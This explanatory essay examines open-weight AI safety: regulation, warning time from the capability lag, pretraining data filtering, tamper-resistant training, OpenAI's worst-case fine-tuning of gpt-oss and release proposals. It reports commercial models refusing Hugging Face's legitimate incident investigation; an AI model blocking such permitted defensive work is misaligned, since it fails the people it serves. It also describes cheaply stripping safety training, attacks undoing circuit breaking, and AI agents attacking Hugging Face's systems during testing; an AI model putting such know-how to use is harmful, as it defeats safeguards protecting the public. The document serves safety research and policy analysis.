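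Some protections may also be harder to remove than refusals. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports few safety tools made for open weights but describes selecting the training data as promising. If a model was never trained on detailed material about a dangerous subject, an attacker has less knowledge to recover. This selection has to happen during pretraining, so a developer who starts from somebody else's model can't do it.

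It is hard to tell how many developers believe removable safeguards aren't worth adding, because few would say so publicly. OpenAI and DeepSeek both wrote that others could remove the safeguards from their open-weight models, but still trained the safeguards in.

### What the law requires

Legal duties vary by jurisdiction, and none of the main ones prescribes an alignment technique. The EU's AI Act has covered developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It exempts free and open-source models from some documentation unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. China regulates services more than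 weights. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment, and under a national standard the model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The United States has no federal statute that requires safety training. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with no exception for open weights. The federal government requires advance notice of new models, according to Stanford HAI. It also runs a voluntary safety review, which MacCarthy wrote in August apparently excluded open-weight models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in December the White House gave frontier developers until the 31st to hire outside safety auditors, and that Congress had three stricter bills before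 it.

The Chinese standard is a useful test of whether law changes what developers do. Its list of risks mostly covers political content, discrimination and individual rights, with little on hacking or biological weapons. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude suggests that Chinese developers put real effort into the political part, yet GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks. Chinese developers can evidently train a model to avoid a subject when they have to.

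### Which explanations fit

Weak incentives fit this evidence better than lack of knowledge or money. Developers train for the refusals that a regulator demands or a familiar benchmark measures, and neglect the rest, sometimes within a single family of models. In security work, users' dislike of needless refusals is a further disincentive, because a cautious model can fail people who are defending a system. Cost matters more for testing and for agents than for simple refusal training, and it matters most to universities and small companies. The evidence is weakest for the explanations that developers expect customers to add their own safeguards or think safeguards in open weights are futile. Both beliefs are convenient for a developer in a hurry, so even a sincere statement of either would not prove that it was the reason a safety method went unused.

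## What does the lag mean for safety?

When open-weight models trail closed ones in capability, people have time to prepare for dangers that closed models have already shown, so a longer capability lag may make the world safer. A longer lag in adopting alignment techniques usually doesn't, because in the meantime people run open-weight models that are easier to misuse and trick. How much either lag matters depends on how fast defenders work and which protections survive once anyone can change the weights.

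### Warning time

The argument that a capability lag gives warning has three premises.

1. A dangerous capability appears first in a closed model, whose developer can watch for misuse, block customers and withdraw the model.
2. An open-weight model reaches the same level some months later.
3. Defenders who learn of the danger from the closed model can use those months to reduce it.

If all three hold, the lag is time to prepare, which is how AISI describes it for computer security. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and in June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which got about as far in AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Anyone who recognised in November what Opus 4.5 could do had almost seven months to prepare for a similar model that no company controlled. On AISI's short tasks, the interval was four months, from Claude Opus 4.6 in February to GLM-5.2. AISI published the comparison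 in July, after both intervals had ended.

The next interval began in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a jump in cyber capability. If open-weight models followed at the same pace, they would catch up between August and November. Kimi K3, released in July, came close to the American frontier in general ability but was well behind it in cyber tests by the British and American governments. Meanwhile, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI to defend themselves.

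Whether a few months are enough depends on what defenders have to do. Hugging Face closed the flaws behind the July attack on its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials within days of detecting the intrusion. But this was one company with skilled engineers, repairing flaws it already knew about. Fixes also take time to reach users, and GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks during that delay. A hospital with old equipment would probably need much longer than a software company.

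The third premise is weakest in biology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that capable models might let attackers act quickly, while a defence against a pandemic virus would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed Covid-19 vaccines. Against such a threat, a lag of seven months is hardly better than one of four months. The lag would help only if governments used it to start long projects earlier.

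The first premise can fail too. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model carried out the attack on Hugging Face during internal testing, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced. Because these were closed models, the lag between closed and open models gave Hugging Face no warning. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that outside evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes have only five days. If evaluators miss a danger in the rush, defenders have less of the lag left in which to prepare.

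Warning time therefore helps defenders in computer security, but only to a limited extent. They also have to prepare again after every jump in model capability, so they gain most from measures that work against several generations of models, such as replacing software that no longer receives updates.

### Who benefits from safety training

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, and that other people can remove the safety training for a few hundred dollars or less. People without the skill to do this can use a copy someone else has altered. Casper and colleagues report that people have already made thousands of such copies.

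Faster adoption of ordinary alignment techniques would therefore help honest users more than it would hinder people who want to misuse a model. An attacker has no reason to keep the alignment training, but a school would want to keep it so that its tutoring program doesn't write abuse.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company and never handle the weights. If the host runs the model unmodified, its customers get whatever refusals the developer trained in, much as they would with a closed model. The host can also add filters and block accounts. Faster adoption of alignment techniques would therefore prevent some misuse, mainly by people who are unwilling or unable to run a model themselves, but it would do little against an organised group with its own hardware.

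Timing matters more for open-weight developers because they can't repair a model after people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If an open-weight developer adopts a better method six months after a release, it can publish a new model, but people who keep using the old one won't get the improvement.

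### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, so a developer who wants lasting protection can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material at all. The most detailed public test of this is *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), a project of EleutherAI and AISI. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data, and compared their knowledge of biology relevant to biological weapons. For safety, they measured this knowledge with a public set of questions about related but harmless facts.

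The filter worked in two steps. A program first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had written. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, stayed in the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then identified which of the rest were really about the dangerous subject. Together, the two steps used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

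The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This took out 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase, including a lot of harmless biology. The researchers made up for the missing text so that every model still trained on 550 billion tokens.

A model could score well above chance on the original multiple-choice test without knowing the material. Always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the choices side by side, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores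 on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

The researchers then acted as attackers and tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier post-training safeguards withstood. The researchers say this isn't much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the scarcer resource. The harmless dataset and tests used in the study cost their makers over $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to collect.

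Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well. A model connected to a search engine could therefore recover some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search engine directly, so the model might add little. That seems right for simple facts, but less so when the model can combine many sources.

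The result may not carry over to larger models. The models in the study were small, had no chat training and were weaker than other open models of their size. Filtering also seems to work for removing knowledge but not for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour in order to refuse it, but doesn't need precise technical facts that appear in only a few documents.

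Filtering may be harder in computer security than in biology, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. The best evidence of a short lag comes from computer security, where filtering may be least useful.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered that model's pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut the amount of text from several biology datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way, and found no clear difference in biology. This is compatible with the *Deep Ignorance* result, because halving the text on a subject leaves far more to learn from than removing almost all of it. Together, the results suggest that a developer's claim to have filtered its data means little unless the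 developer says how much it removed. *Deep Ignorance* found that none of the frontier developers who mentioned such filtering had given precise details. Outsiders can copy the *Deep Ignorance* work because the team released its models and code.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training has the same goal but is applied after pretraining. In a common form, the developer simulates an attacker's changes to the model and trains it to make such changes less effective. A related method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material but leaves its other processing intact.

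In studies cited by O'Brien and colleagues, attacks undid existing versions of these methods within several hundred training steps or fewer. The team left TAR, a well-known method, out of its own experiments because it was expensive and delicate to run. In earlier tests, TAR had also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, and it had still not withstood attacks well. In the team's experiments, even harmless further training soon undid circuit breaking, though not filtering. A company could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to its own documents.

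Circuit breaking made models worse at using a dangerous passage included in the prompt, which filtering had failed to do. The two methods together withstood more kinds of attack than either alone, but no combination withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the missing information.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make tampering burdensome. That still helps if it raises the cost from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands, because far fewer people could pay. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel think it is far too early to dismiss these safeguards, though they acknowledge the criticisms.

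### OpenAI's worst-case test

If a safeguard might not last, a developer can test what the model could do without it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Most developers had tested only the version they planned to release, which can mislead. On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. After OpenAI trained the refusals away, the same model scored above OpenAI's baseline for human experts.

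OpenAI assumed an attacker who had specialist data, expertise in reinforcement learning and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers took that role. For biology, they trained gpt-oss on relevant problems and on using a web browser. For computer security, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

Training improved the biology scores substantially. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one test and lost on all the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. The security training hardly helped. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks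 without hints, and OpenAI attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon on a promising approach.

*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss, like o3, was below OpenAI's "High" level of risk. OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model was already about as good.

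This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but it has limits. OpenAI's datasets were fairly small and its tools simple, so a real attacker might get more capability out of the model. OpenAI also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look somewhat more dangerous relative to them than it probably is.

OpenAI itself describes a more serious weakness in the comparison with existing models. Each developer could show that its release adds only a little to the last one, but a series of these small steps could still make a very dangerous model freely available. Özcan and colleagues also object that the approach depends on a baseline that keeps changing and on OpenAI's internal rules, without external oversight. OpenAI did involve SecureBio and METR, but neither could have stopped the release. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of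 similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

### Open weights in defence and research

Supporters of open release argue that open-weight models strengthen defence. They say that attackers will use capable, unrestricted models regardless of the rules, that defenders need models of similar ability, and that closed models may refuse to help defenders.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is their best example. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events left by the attacking agents. The company wanted AI agents to read the log, rebuild the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which meant sending a model large amounts of genuine attack code. The commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. CBS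 News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among these models.

Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and an analysis that would usually take days took hours. The analysis sent no stolen credentials or attack data outside the company. The company now advises others to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

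The case supports the premise that closed models can fail defenders when they need help. It also weakens the warning-time argument, which assumes that defenders can use the best closed models while attackers wait for open ones. GLM-5.2 was useful even though it was months behind the frontier, so defenders may not need the newest model for this kind of work.

One case doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because it didn't refuse, and an attacker would value that too. Closed developers could solve much of the problem by approving security teams in advance. But a company that wasn't approved before an attack couldn't wait for approval during one, and some companies would still not want to send their data elsewhere. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

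The research argument for open weights is stronger. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research on a nearly frontier model possible, and AISI says some of its work requires access to weights. The public reproductions of Constitutional AI, character training and deliberative alignment all started from models that someone else had released, so without open weights few outsiders could have reproduced a safety method.

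Researchers need access to the weights, but a developer could give it to them without giving it to everyone. Toh and Jain propose such access for auditors and people who test a model's defences. But the developer or a regulator would then decide who counts as a researcher, and might exclude a small university group or a critic of the company. Older open-weight models are enough for many studies, so research alone is a weak reason to publish the most capable models immediately.

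### Publishing alignment methods

A company can keep its weights private and still publish how it aligned the model. Other developers could then use the method to make their models safer, and outsiders could find faults in it. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of managing open-weight risks needs openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Amodei points to recent work by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but such work can help only if the developers of those models can read it.

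The argument against publishing alignment methods is that they also make models more useful. Anyone who copied the InstructGPT method (Ouyang et al.) got a better product, with or without the safety part. If published methods help competitors catch up, the leading developers can give less advance warning and have more reason to rush their own testing.

Secrecy does not seem to stop competitors from catching up where demand is strong, since DeepSeek soon had a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 without access to OpenAI's method. Secrecy may mainly delay the spread of methods that few companies are racing to copy, such as character training and many safety methods. Publishing a data filter or a refusal dataset probably does little for a competitor's sales. Publishing a general recipe for reinforcement learning does much more, so the argument against publication applies more to such recipes than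 to safety work.

Developers may also have good reason to leave out some details. OpenAI described its worst-case test of gpt-oss only in outline and did not release the altered models, because a full account could have helped attackers. Another developer could adopt the idea from that outline, but outsiders could not use it to check the results.

### Proposals for release

RAND's call for evaluations suited to open weights is one of several proposals to make testing stricter as models become more capable. Özcan and colleagues want common standards for deciding whether a model at a given capability level is safe to publish under current conditions and, if not, what would be needed first. They also want stronger defences outside AI, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These defences would also help against models already released, which new release rules cannot affect.

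Toh and Jain propose a more restrictive version with three tiers. Small models for learning would have open weights. Models for research and business would come with identity checks and usage rules that tighten with capability. Only approved organisations could use the most capable models, and their weights would stay private. A regulator would assess each model's capability, autonomy, field of use and demonstrated safety, and assign it to the most restrictive tier that any of these indicated. Because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, this rule would probably have kept several of them from the public. But a national regulator could not stop a foreign developer from publishing the same kind of model.

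Staged release is less restrictive. The developer first gives limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and publishes the weights later. Casper and colleagues value it because the developer can still change its safeguards or its plans during the first stage. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a short example. This gives defenders more warning, but publishing the weights is still irreversible, so staged release works only if the developer is prepared to stop when the first stage goes badly.

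The Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading American developers the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. They could do this by releasing older models, which they currently keep closed, partly for fear of distillation.

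The delay would be hard to choose. Publishing year-old models would add little danger, but developers could already download better ones from China. Developers would want two-month-old models, but publishing those would remove much of the warning time. The institute concedes that few models may be both strong enough to attract developers and safe enough to publish.

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* takes the position closest to no restriction. It appeared on 24 July 2026, after Kimi K3 had come close to American frontier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The letter had 25 signatories that day (Lichtenberg, 2026), 77 three days later (PPC Land) and more than 270 by 3 August (Microsoft,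 *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). They include Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban and "premature restrictions" because they expect open models to spread the benefits of AI, limit the power of a few providers and help defenders. They call for testing and for protections tied to demonstrated harms.

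Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals. He wants limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks tests before release should settle both questions. He accepts that this would work only if China took part, and thinks it might, because biological weapons threaten China too.

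Anthropic's critics pointed out that when an export-control order in June led the company to switch off two of its models worldwide, it objected that other models already offered the same capability. The Next Web observed that the letter's supporters were making much the same case, since restricting one kind of model takes it only from people who obey the rules. This is a good argument against banning use, but a weaker one against testing before release, which would bind the developer rather than the user.

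Both sides have money at stake. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that American companies' calls to slow AI development reflect both safety concerns and commercial anxiety about cheaper Chinese models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel", and his worry also applies to the Manhattan Institute's proposed antitrust exemption. On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them servers. These interests are a reason to have independent testers, whichever proposal a government adopts.

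Anthropic and the signatories both want testing, and neither wants a ban. They disagree about whether a developer must pass a test before it publishes weights. Waiting for demonstrated harm is risky when nobody can withdraw the model that caused it. The capability lag can reduce this risk, because evaluators can find a danger in closed models before open-weight models reach similar ability. If evaluators found that a closed model gave real help with an attack, governments could require the next open-weight models of similar ability to pass a worst-case test for that danger. Governments would have only a few months to set the requirement, so evaluators would have to publish their findings much sooner than AISI published its comparison of Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2.
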